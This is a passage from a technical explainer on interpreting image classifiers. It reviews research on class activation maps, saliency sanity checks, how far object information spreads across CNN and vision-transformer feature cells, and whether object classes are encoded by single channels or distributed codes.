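AnchorNet, a small network by Yang and colleagues, uses no padding, so every cell depends on a patch of K × K pixels that lies entirely within the photograph. For a photograph H pixels wide and a stride of S pixels, the grid has (H − K) / S + 1 cells per side, rounded down. AnchorNet has a receptive field of 95 pixels and a stride of 8, so a 224-pixel photograph gives 17 × 17 cells. ResNet-50 can't do this at its usual input size, because its 427-pixel receptive field is larger than the 224-pixel photograph.

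In AnchorNet, a bright cell marks useful pixels. Yang and colleagues used its class activation map to choose patches for a ResNet-50 to classify. Accuracy was 71.6% with one chosen patch, compared with 58.5% with one random patch. With five patches, it was 75.7% for chosen patches and 70.8% for random ones. They had fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on patches that AnchorNet chose, which may account for some of the difference.

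Each cell corresponds to an exact patch of the photograph, but the patch covers 18% of the image, so it locates an object only roughly. No cell can combine details more than 95 pixels apart, such as the head and tail of a large animal. The borders also contribute less when the network averages the cells, because a pixel near the centre belongs to more than 100 patches and the top-left pixel to only one.

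Leaving out padding can also hurt tasks that depend on position. Islam and colleagues trained VGG-16 from scratch to label every pixel with an object class. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without it.

### Brightness where nothing can affect the score

If the cells in the map have the wrong values, tracing them perfectly back to pixels won't help. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, using a network that could not use the lower part of the photograph.

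They modified VGG-16 so that its last 14 × 14 feature map fed directly into the fully connected layers. They then fixed all the weights from the bottom nine rows of cells at zero, so only the top five rows could affect the class scores. The receptive fields of those five rows cover the top 170 rows of pixels in the image. The bottom 54 rows, 24% of the image, could not influence any score. The network still classified 66.5% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without this restriction.

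The test images showed one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 of them by joining parts of two photographs and another 100 with an image generator. They measured the strength of each map in the dead zone as a percentage of its strength overall, where strength is the square root of the sum of squared values. A uniform map would score 49%.

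| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, but like Grad-CAM they give each channel a single weight for the whole grid, so a channel that supports "dog" in the top rows also brightens rows that don't affect the network's output. Eigen-CAM scores about the same as a uniform map, which is expected because it never uses the layers after the feature map.

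Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyse a simple CNN with random weights, more than 20 channels and a single linear layer after max pooling. They prove that Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the underlying patch isn't completely black, even in the part of the grid that the network can't use. They note that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. But in ResNet-50, average pooling gives every cell the same weights, so no cell can be excluded in this way.

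HiResCAM avoids the error because it uses each cell's own weights, which are zero in the bottom nine rows. But its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the photograph, although only the bottom 24% has no effect on the score. Pixels in the strip between can change the score because they lie in the receptive fields of cells further up the grid. This mismatch comes entirely from stretching the grid, so the exact map of a ResNet-50 can have it too.

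### What passing the weight-randomisation check proves

A widely used check tests whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from a trained network with maps from the same architecture with random weights. One can randomise the weights all at once or layer by layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain anything the network learned. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with maps from a normally trained network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists rank correlation and structural similarity among the measures they used to compare maps.

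Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed. So did a method that multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the two failed methods as essentially edge detectors. Their maps can look convincing because the object's outline is in the photograph regardless of the network's weights.

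Passing the randomization check shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it puts the importance in the right place. If all of Grad-CAM's maps were turned upside down, the rank correlation between the trained and random versions would be the same, so the upside-down maps would pass too. Grad-CAM itself passes the check and still marks the wrong place when it brightens the dead zone. The textbook therefore presents the check as a necessary condition, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) treats it as one of several minimal requirements.

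A failure isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to label only one of them. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different for a network with random weights. Such pictures test location better than randomizing the weights does, because the experimenter knows which object should be bright.

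### Late features still match the image quite finely

Despite these problems, bright cells often fall on the object. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) offers evidence that helps explain why. The paper studies a network with five convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet. Each cell in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 163 pixels wide in an image 227 pixels wide, and neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart.

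In one experiment, researchers rebuilt photographs from patches of other photographs. For each cell, they searched a database of at least a million patches for those with the most similar feature vectors, and put the matching 16 × 16 patches at the centre of the cell's receptive field. In the rebuilt images, other eyes and noses replaced a cat's eyes and nose in the right places, and other tyres replaced a bicycle's tyres. The result would have been a jumble if the vectors had reflected all parts of the receptive field equally.

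They also tested the features on keypoints (marked places such as an animal's left eye) in photographs from VOC 2011. They compared the features with SIFT, an older hand-designed description of small image patches.

| Test | CNN features | SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Name a keypoint from the nearest cell | 54% (last layer), 56% (layer before) | 51% |
| Transfer keypoints by aligning similar photographs | 24.9% (layer before last) | 24.7% |
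| Find keypoints within a given object box | 42.5% (last layer) | 28.4% |

For the last two tests, a keypoint counted as correct if its error was within a tenth of the object's longer side, which is a loose standard. In the third, both methods also used the keypoint's position in a similar training photograph as a guide. Even so, features that mixed up everything in a 163-pixel field would be unlikely to beat SIFT by 14 points. When Long and colleagues moved the classifiers one pixel at a time around a cat's left eye and nose, the strongest responses were often less than one cell spacing (16 pixels) from the keypoint.

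This is compatible with Sacha and colleagues' findings, because a cell's vector can mainly describe the centre of its receptive field in ordinary photographs and still change when someone deliberately alters distant pixels. Both results fit a bell-shaped curve with long tails for the influence of pixels on the vector.

A match based on the whole vector is also weaker evidence about a class activation map, because the output layer weights each channel separately. The match may depend mostly on channels that describe the centre, while the class score depends more on a few that respond to the wider scene. Even when a bright cell does reflect the pixels beneath it, those pixels may show only water, which raises the score for "duck".

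Long and colleagues tested a much shallower network than ResNet-50. ResNet-50's last cells have receptive fields more than two and a half times as wide as those in their network, and tiles twice as wide. Their results make it reasonable to expect some alignment in deeper networks, but don't show how much remains.

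## Does each cell carry information about the whole image?

A cell in ResNet-50's last feature map can receive input from nearly the whole photograph, but the pixels near the centre of its receptive field influence it most. Only experiments can show how much information it carries about distant objects. If it carries a lot, someone could read a dog's class from a cell over the lawn, and it would make little sense to say that one region of the grid stores the information about the dog.

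The claim can be tested by changing the photograph. A cell away from an object carries information about it if changing only the object changes what can be read from that cell. An ideal experiment would go like this:

1. Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and make a copy in which a cat replaces the dog and all other pixels stay the same.
2. Run the network on both, and take the vector from one cell well away from the animal.
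3. Apply the same readout to both vectors, and check whether it gives "dog" for the first and "cat" for the second.

If the two vectors are identical, the cell carries no information about which animal was there. If they differ but the readout gives the same answer, the cell carries some information about the animal, though perhaps only about its brightness. Replacing the dog with another dog is a useful control because the readout's answer should stay the same.

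### Why accurate background cells are not enough

A simpler experiment would be to read the class from background cells in ordinary photographs and count the correct answers. The trouble is that scenery also predicts the class. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A cell that holds only the colour of the ground then identifies the animal with 90% accuracy, although nothing from the animal has reached it. Swapping the animals reveals this:

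| Photograph | Read from a cell that holds only the ground | Read from a cell that holds the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow |
| Camel pasted over the cow | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel |
| Cow pasted over the camel | Camel | Cow |

The ground cell's vector is the same for both members of each pair, so any readout of it gives the same answer for both and is right exactly half the time. Accuracy above 50% on such pairs has to come from the animal.

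### Masking the object

Karjauv ran a similar experiment on the ImageNet validation photographs, covering the object instead of swapping it. The experiment used five networks, of which EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are CNNs, Swin is a transformer, and MaxViT combines convolutions with a transformer's attention layers. All five end in a 7 × 7 grid, average pooling and a linear output layer.

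Karjauv applied each network's output layer to every cell and recorded which class ranked first. This is the calculation behind a class activation map, but done for all 1,000 classes. A cell counted as an object cell if its tile overlapped a labelled box around the object, and as a background cell otherwise. Karjauv then repeated the test with everything inside the boxes covered, and again with everything outside them covered.

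| | Photographs labelled correctly | Right class first in at least one object cell | Share of object cells with the right class first | Right class first in at least one background cell | The same, with the object masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4% | 93.7% | 44.0% | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 94.3% | 33.7% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7% | 94.7% | 58.3% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
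| Swin | 83.1% | 94.2% | 75.2% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 84.7% | 94.8% | 77.3% | 90.3% | 37.9% |

For ResNet-50 and this readout, the claim that each cell holds the whole image is false. The right class ranks first in only a third of the object cells. If every cell held a copy of the pooled vector, the right class would rank first in about 80% of cells, on the object or off it, because the network labels 80.3% of photographs correctly. The claim is much closer to true for Swin and MaxViT.

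The figures above 93% are less impressive than they look, since one object cell out of as many as 49 is enough. They are no higher than the networks' top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right class is among the five best guesses for the whole image.

Covering the background made little difference to the object cells. In ResNet-50, the share of object cells whose top-ranked class was correct fell from 33.7% to 33.5%, and the largest change in any network was a fall of 1.8 percentage points. On average, then, the class information in object cells doesn't depend on the background.

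Some background hits could be weak guesses. These networks have no class for "nothing here", so some object class ranks first even in a cell over empty sky. Karjauv tried discarding cells with low scores on several measures of confidence. One setting lowered ConvNeXt's background rate from 55.2% to 45.4%, but also lowered the share of correct object cells from 58.3% to 54.1%. In Swin, a setting that lowered the share of correct object cells by a similar amount left the background rate at 85.7%, so most of its background hits were not weak guesses.

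### What the drops measure

Masking the object lowered the background rate by 53.4 points in Swin and 5.8 points in ResNet-50. Each drop is a difference between two totals that may come from different photographs, so it may not equal the share of photographs in which a background cell had received information about the object.

For ResNet-50, 34.5% of photographs had a background hit with the object visible, and 28.7% had one with it masked. In at least 5.8% of photographs, therefore, the hit depended on the object being visible. The share is exactly 5.8% if every photograph in the second group was also in the first. If the groups didn't overlap, the share is 34.5%, and masking created new hits in another 28.7% of photographs.

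Masking does create hits. ResNet-50's background rate for jacamars, a family of tropical birds, rose from 33.3% to 71.8% when the bird was covered, and its rate for soup bowls rose from 0% to 20%. Both rises are among the 20 largest across 1,000 classes, and each class has at most 50 photographs, so chance probably exaggerates them. Karjauv suggests that features of the surroundings, such as foliage or tableware, may have more influence once the main object is gone.

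The mask itself is another possible cause. In one photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50's background cells gave "spider web". When a mask covered the spider, some of them switched to "garden spider". Karjauv used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web, and the cells gave "spider web" again. Putting the same mask over the edited picture made some of them switch to "garden spider", and so did masks of other colours. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a mask can change what is read from nearby cells even when it covers no object.

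The hits that remain after the object is masked mostly reflect the surrounding scene. In Swin, the background rate for "basketball" was 100% with the ball visible and 96% with it covered, apparently because the players and the court were still visible. The figures were the same for "bearskin", the tall fur hat worn by some ceremonial guards, whose uniforms remained in view.

The test also doesn't measure how far information travels. A background cell may be right next to the box, where its receptive field covers much of the object, yet a hit there counts as much as one in the far corner. And the test considers only the top-ranked class, so it misses a cell in which the visible dog raises "dog" from 400th place to second.

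### Two CNNs with very different drops

Karjauv concludes that object evidence is more widely distributed in transformers and stays closer to the object in CNNs. The five networks fit this pattern, but four smaller ones in the same paper complicate it. Karjauv trained these four from scratch on ImageNet, all with average pooling, and gave each either a linear output layer or a three-layer head with ReLUs between the layers.

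| | Share of object cells with the right class first | Right class first in at least one background cell | The same, with the object masked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, linear | 52.8% | 60.8% | 14.9% | 45.9 |
| ResNet-18, three layers | 16.3% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.0 |
| Vision transformer, linear | 49.7% | 71.9% | 22.1% | 49.8 |
| Vision transformer, three layers | 47.4% | 70.2% | 21.9% | 48.3 |

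With a linear output layer, ResNet-18's drop is almost as large as the transformer's and about eight times ResNet-50's. The reach of the filters can't explain the difference between the two ResNets, because their receptive fields are nearly the same size by the usual calculation (435 pixels for ResNet-18 and 427 for ResNet-50). EfficientNet's blocks also spread global information by averaging each channel over the whole grid and using the results to rescale the channels in every cell. This may contribute to EfficientNet's drop of 30.7 points, but it can't explain ResNet-18's drop, because ResNet-18 has no such layers.

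The second row suggests another reason for the small drop. With the three-layer head, ResNet-18 classifies whole photographs slightly better (71.4% compared with 70.5%), but it ranks the right class first in far fewer single cells, both on and off the object. This head works poorly on single cells, perhaps because it relies on features that only pooling combines, so it has few background hits to lose.

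The same could be true of ResNet-50, which had the lowest share of correct object cells among the five larger networks. Its background cells may therefore hold more information about the object than its drop of 5.8 points indicates. A readout trained on single cells would be a fairer test.

### Hard photographs, crowded scenes and drawn shapes

ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 labelled only 7.2% of them correctly, but the right class ranked first in at least one cell in 38.9% of them. For MaxViT, the figures were 23.3% and 56.9%. Some increase is inevitable because a grid of 49 cells allows many more guesses than a single label, but allowing five guesses for the whole image raised ResNet-50's accuracy only to 24.8%. ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so the cells where the right class ranked first may have been on the object or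 in the background.

For scenes with several objects, Karjauv used MS-COCO, a photo collection that outlines 80 kinds of object pixel by pixel. The networks had learned their features without class labels, and Karjauv trained only a linear output layer on their whole-image vectors. Each training photograph had one label, picked at random from the objects in it.

| | Share of object cells with the right class first | Right class first in at least one background cell | The same, with the object masked |
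|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (DINO) | 59.0% | 83.8% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-50 (CLIP) | 44.8% | 75.7% | 53.1% |
| ConvNeXt (DINOv3) | 66.3% | 81.4% | 76.5% |
| Transformer (DINO) | 16.1% | 90.5% | 84.2% |
| Transformer (DINOv2) | 69.0% | 93.2% | 77.1% |

The names in brackets are training methods. Background cells often gave the right class here, but they mostly still did so when the object was covered. Lucky guesses are more likely with only 80 classes, and everyday objects tend to appear together. The masking was also less complete than on ImageNet. It followed the object's outline, so a covered giraffe would leave a giraffe-shaped cut-out. Karjauv also removed annotations for objects that covered less than 1% of the picture, so a small second giraffe could have stayed in view.

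In another of Karjauv's experiments, a program drew three to five shapes from 20 classes at random places on a plain background, so scenery gave no clue. During training, each picture was labeled with only one of its shapes, picked at random. The picture doesn't indicate which shape was picked, so a network can do no better than name any visible shape, which matches the label about 26% of the time (the average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5). ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer both reached this level.

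If every cell held the same summary of the picture, a cell on a triangle would be about as likely to give "circle" as "triangle", and around 26% of object cells would match the shape beneath them. In ResNet-18, 94% matched, so the cells evidently differ, and the strongest class in each is usually that of the shape beneath it. The cells could still carry weaker traces of the other shapes, which Karjauv might have found by masking one shape at a time.

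In the transformer, 63% of object cells matched, falling to 35.5% with longer training. That is closer to what a shared summary would produce. However, Karjauv used a light training recipe that may not suit transformers, and warns against treating the gap as a difference between architectures.

### A separate probe for every position

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) trained readouts on single cells to compare a ResNet-50 with two vision transformers. One transformer classified from a summary token, and the other from the average of its patch tokens, as ResNet-50 classifies from the average of its cells. All three were trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million photographs.

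For each position in the grid, they fitted a linear probe to predict the photograph's ImageNet class, using 10 training photographs per class. They then averaged the accuracy over all positions. In ResNet-50, the probes did poorly in early layers and much better in layers near the end. The transformer with average pooling behaved similarly. In the transformer with a summary token, probes on the patch tokens did poorly even in the last layers.

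How a network pools its cells therefore seems to matter, as well as whether it uses convolutions. Raghu and colleagues found that in the last layer of the average-pooling transformer, a probe on the first token was almost as accurate as a probe on the average of all tokens. The first token belongs to the top-left corner, which rarely contains the main object. Local scenery is unlikely to explain this result, because a small corner of a photograph should predict the class much less well than the whole photograph. The researchers conclude that the late tokens in this network are largely interchangeable.

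The evidence is weaker for ResNet-50. Raghu and colleagues didn't alter the object, so a probe on a corner cell could have learned to recognise sky or grass. They also compared each cell's vectors with patches of the input photographs by checking whether both ranked the same photographs as similar. A late cell in ResNet-50 resembled patches from a broad area about equally, whereas most patch tokens in the summary-token transformer clearly resembled their own patch most. Neighbouring patches of a photograph look alike, which would make the match less specific in any network, but this can't explain why it was less specific in ResNet-50 than in the transformer.

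Karjauv got a different result for a transformer with a summary token. When the output layer was applied to each patch token, the correct class ranked first for 72.7% of the tokens on the object. This doesn't necessarily contradict the probes' poor results. Raghu and colleagues averaged over the whole grid, including the background, whereas the 72.7% covers only tokens on the object. They also fitted each probe to only 10 photographs per class, in which the object could be anywhere, while Karjauv's output layer was trained on all of ImageNet.

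### A few background tokens that hold the whole image

In some transformers, global information collects in a small number of background tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of the patch tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These high-norm tokens mostly lay in uniform areas, where a patch looked much like its neighbours.

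They took one token at random from each photograph, either high-norm or ordinary, and trained a linear probe to predict the class from it.

| Probe trained on | ImageNet | Aircraft models | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| One high-norm token | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% |
| One ordinary token | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% |

The aircraft and car results are the strongest evidence that background tokens carry information about the object. Plain sky looks much the same behind every model of aircraft, so a background token that identifies the model with 79.1% accuracy must have received information from the aircraft. These photographs partly control for the background, as an intervention would. On ImageNet, where scenery helps more with identification, the accuracy gap between object and background tokens was only about three points.

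The high-norm tokens carried less information about their own position. A linear probe correctly identified the source patch for 22.8% of high-norm tokens and 41.7% of ordinary ones. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store global information. When they retrained the network with a few spare tokens, called registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

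The effect varies across transformers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ImageNet probe on more networks.

| Probe trained on | DINOv2, largest | OpenCLIP-B | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image vector | 81.6% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| One high-norm token | 68.3% | 69.5% | 76.2% |
| One ordinary token | 50.0% | 59.2% | 74.1% |

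Swin has no summary token and averages its patch tokens. An ordinary token predicts the class nearly as well as a high-norm one, and neither does much worse than the average of all tokens. Class information seems to be available at most positions rather than only a few. This fits Karjauv's finding that the right class usually appears in Swin's background cells and often disappears from them when the object is masked.

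The information in the high-norm tokens may also be less like a class label than "global information" suggests. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, in DINOv2, the features in these tokens relate more to structure and texture, while those in registers relate more to recognisable concepts.

### Whether CNNs have the same route

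Attention lets any token take in information from any other token in a single step. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, argue that patch tokens start to become abnormal when they copy from the summary token. They followed tokens through the layers of a DINOv2 model on 100 photographs. The background tokens that later became abnormal put unusually high weight on the summary token, up to 40% of their attention in layer 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17.

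To test whether the copying was a cause, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention a patch token could give the summary token. Tighter limits made the abnormal norms smaller. When they blocked this attention completely, the average abnormal norm fell from 523 to 124, while the norms of other tokens changed much less. Norms measure only the length of the vectors, so these results are indirect evidence about the class information in them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high norms to a small set of neurons, which suggests that the copying is only part of the mechanism.

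A plain CNN has no attention and no summary token, so information about an object can reach a distant cell only through overlapping filters, layer by layer. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found no high-norm cells in ResNets. They also identified the cell whose vector was closest in direction to the whole-image vector and checked whether it lay inside the object's box.

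| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| With class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% |
| DINO, without labels | 71.1% | 45.3% |
| OpenCLIP, with captions | 53.9% | 39.8% |

Even in the ResNets, the cell most similar to the whole-image vector lay outside the box in about three to five photographs out of ten. This doesn't show that the cell had received information about the object. A ResNet computes that vector by averaging its cells, so if a beach fills most of the grid, a cell over plain sand may be the closest match.

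Shi and colleagues ranked a transformer's image patches by how similar their final vectors were to the summary token, covered the most similar patches in the photograph, and ran the network again. Covering more than half of the patches this way didn't reduce accuracy, and in one case accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Covering the least similar patches lowered accuracy by as much as 60 points. The network therefore hardly needed the pixels in the patches most similar to the summary token, so the information about the class in those patches' final vectors had probably come from elsewhere in the photograph.

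When attention in every layer of a transformer was restricted to small windows, which makes it more like a CNN, the most similar token was on the object 59.8% of the time, up from 50.1%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. These results support the idea that long-range attention spreads object information into the background and helps the network classify images.

### How much a single vector can hold

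A cell in ResNet-50's last feature map has 2,048 numbers. The regression experiments by Razavian and colleagues suggest that this is enough to describe a whole scene.

They used the 4,096 numbers in a fully connected layer to predict facial features and, for the 20 classes in the VOC photographs, the positions of object parts such as an animal's legs. One weighted sum gave a part's horizontal position and another its vertical position. On average, 27.8% of the predictions were off by no more than a tenth of the object's longer side. Searching the grid of the last convolutional layer for the best match, which uses the layout of the cells directly, got 33.3% right, so flattening the grid into a single vector had lost surprisingly little information about position.

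Another test used 18,900 weighted sums to predict which of 21 classes (20 kinds of object, plus background) was present at each point of a 30 × 30 picture. The predictions scored 20.7 out of 100, while the best specialised method of the time scored 47.5. The result was crude, but the network had been trained only to name objects, without labels for their locations.

This shows that a few thousand numbers can encode the rough layout of a scene, but not that any single convolutional cell does. A fully connected layer weights each cell separately, so it can record that an eye was in the top left and a mouth below it. Average pooling discards the order of the cells, so a pooled vector can contain positions only if the channels already encode them, for instance with the help of zero-padding.

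### Why indifference to order proves little

If all the cells held the same description of the whole image, rearranging them would make no difference. But finding that rearrangement makes no difference does not show that each cell holds information about the whole image. This limits what can be concluded about individual cells from the shuffling experiments in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, which used VGG-16 and CIFAR-100, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in 100 classes.

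| Training | Testing | Layers shuffled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | None | 74.10% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Last 30% | 74.07% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Last 54% | 71.44% |
| Normal | Shuffled | Last 30% | 23.49% |

The network that fell only from 74.10% to 71.44% had shuffling in those layers throughout its training, which shows that a network can learn to do without the order of its cells. An ordinary VGG-16 did much worse, at 23.49%, when the shuffling came only at test time. This is evidence that its cells are not all alike, because shuffling identical cells would have changed nothing.

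The shuffling rearranged each channel separately, so a cell's value for "fur" could end up in one place and its value for "ear" in another. Afterwards, no cell's vector described any single part of the picture. The networks that still performed well must have relied on how strongly each channel responded overall, which doesn't require any cell to carry information about the others.

Average pooling gives the same result whatever the order of the cells, but no single cell has to contain that result. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built image classifiers on this principle. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace many of the 3 × 3 filters, so each cell in the last feature map depends on a patch of at most 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the image. BagNets keep ResNet-50's average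 pooling and linear output layer.

Rearranging the final cells of a BagNet does not change its answer, as in ResNet-50, but each cell can hold information only about its own patch of the image. Replacing a dog outside that patch with a cat would leave the cell's vector exactly the same, so the swap test would be clearly negative. The right class was still among the network's five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With smaller patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet. A network can therefore classify images well, and give the same answer when its cells are rearranged, without any cell holding information about the whole image.

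Ordinary CNNs may work partly like this. Brendel and Bethge replaced patches of a photograph with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the individual changes in the class score add up to the joint change when the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true in VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed more interaction between patches. Even exact additivity would not prove that the cells are local, because the effects would still add up if a network copied a fixed fraction of each cell's evidence into every other cell.

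BagNets also give a real example of the problem with scenery. The patches with the strongest evidence for "tench", a freshwater fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. A cell over the fingers can therefore give the right class without any information from the fish. ResNet-50 may use the same clue. In Karjauv's experiment, "tench" ranked first in at least one background cell in 32.7% of tench photographs, and in 55.1% when a mask covered the fish, although the mask itself may have caused some of the increase.

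## Is an object's class held by a few channels or by many?

Even when one cell is enough to identify a dog, the evidence could be in one of the cell's 2,048 channels or in a pattern across hundreds of them. One view is that training produces detectors, which are channels that each respond to one kind of object. The other is that training produces a joint code, in which each channel responds to something that several classes share and only the combination of responses identifies a class.

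| | Detectors | Joint code |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | A channel responds to nearly all members of one class and to little else | A channel responds to several classes |
| Removing one channel | One class suffers badly | Many classes suffer slightly |
| Channels a linear readout needs | One or a few per class | Dozens or more |

These predictions are less clear-cut in practice. If a network has six dog detectors, removing one may do little. A channel can also be essential without being selective. The usual index of selectivity, which *On the importance of single directions for generalization* adapted from neuroscience, compares a channel's mean activation for its favourite class, μ_max, with its mean for all other classes, μ_rest:

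selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The selectivity index is 0 if all classes activate the channel equally and 1 if only one class activates it. In the earlier toy code, dogs activate channels A and B, cats only A, and foxes only B. Channel A's mean activation is 1 for dogs and 0.5 across cats and foxes, so its selectivity is (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.33. Channel B has the same low selectivity, yet deleting it makes dogs indistinguishable from cats.

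### Counting the channels a readout needs

Agrawal and colleagues counted channels directly. They gave their older network only the part of each VOC photograph inside a labelled box, and took the largest value of each of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer.

They first tried each channel alone as a detector. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had a channel that came close to a grandmother cell. They then counted how many channels a readout needs for each class:

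1. Train a linear classifier for the class on all 256 channels.
2. Rank the channels by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
3. Train a new classifier on the top channel alone, then on the top 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on.
4. Find the smallest set that reaches 50% or 90% of the average precision with all 256.

| Class | Channels for 50% | Channels for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
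| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the layer has a few channels like grandmother cells but that most of its code is distributed. The gap between the two columns supports this conclusion. For bicycles, three channels give half of the full score, but it takes 35 to reach 90% of it, so even the classes with good detectors depend on many other channels for the rest.

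The counts may be too high, because the top-weighted channels aren't necessarily the best set of their size. A classifier splits the weight between channels that carry the same information, and a channel with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The set sizes tested were also coarse, so a count of 100 means that 80 channels were too few and 100 were enough.

In another test, they listed the 50 most useful channels for each of the 20 classes and found little overlap between the lists, which they took as further evidence of a distributed code. This evidence is weak. The lists have 1,000 entries in total but there are only 256 channels, so two lists must share at least 15% of their channels on average, whatever the code. Random lists would share 19.5% on average. And if classes did use separate channels, that would fit groups of specialised detectors better than a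 code in which each channel serves many classes.

Agrawal and colleagues also discarded parts of the feature map before training the classifiers, to see which parts mattered. The scores below are mean average precision.

| What they kept | Naming the objects in a photograph | Finding each object's box |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.6 | 47.6 |
| Only whether each activation is above zero | 60.8 | 45.7 |
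| Everything, but with the cells shuffled | 59.5 | Not tested |
| Only each channel's largest value | 62.5 | 25.4 |

The shuffling moved whole cells, so each cell's vector stayed intact. Classifying an object depends on which channels are active and very little on where they are active, but finding the object's bounding box depends heavily on location.

About 28% of the activations in this layer are above zero. Discarding their strengths and keeping only which ones are above zero lowers performance by 4.8 points. In the two fully connected layers that follow, the loss is under half a point. This rules out a code that relies mainly on fine gradations of activity, but it doesn't decide between detectors and a joint code, since detectors that are simply on or off could produce the same result.

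### Channels that look like detectors

The best-known evidence for detectors comes from a network trained without object labels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each channel, they collected the 60 images that activated it most and cut out the regions responsible. Online workers then named the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. A channel's precision was the share of images that did fit.

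Around 60% of the channels in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the last convolutional layer, after pooling, 141 of the 256 channels appeared to detect objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each of the six responded most strongly to a different type of lamp. In a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, 15 channels responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs.

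Objects also affected the network's classifications. When Zhou and colleagues removed as much of each bedroom photograph as they could without changing the network's label, the bed remained in 87% of cases.

The lamp channels show that a network can have object detectors without having one channel per object. This network also had to name scenes, not the objects in them. A bedroom channel would detect one of its output classes, but the researchers found channels for beds, lamps and walls, which together identify a bedroom. They describe objects as "a distributed code for scenes". The same channels can therefore detect individual objects and jointly encode scenes.

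Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates the naming of channels. It uses about 60,000 images, labelled to show where over a thousand concepts appear, such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For each concept, it compares the region where a channel is active with the region labelled as the concept, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. If the result is above 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for that concept.

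That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their area. It is still well above chance for rare concepts. If a channel's active region and the concept each cover 1% of all pixels, random placement would give a score of about 0.005.

### Why the choice of measure changes the answer

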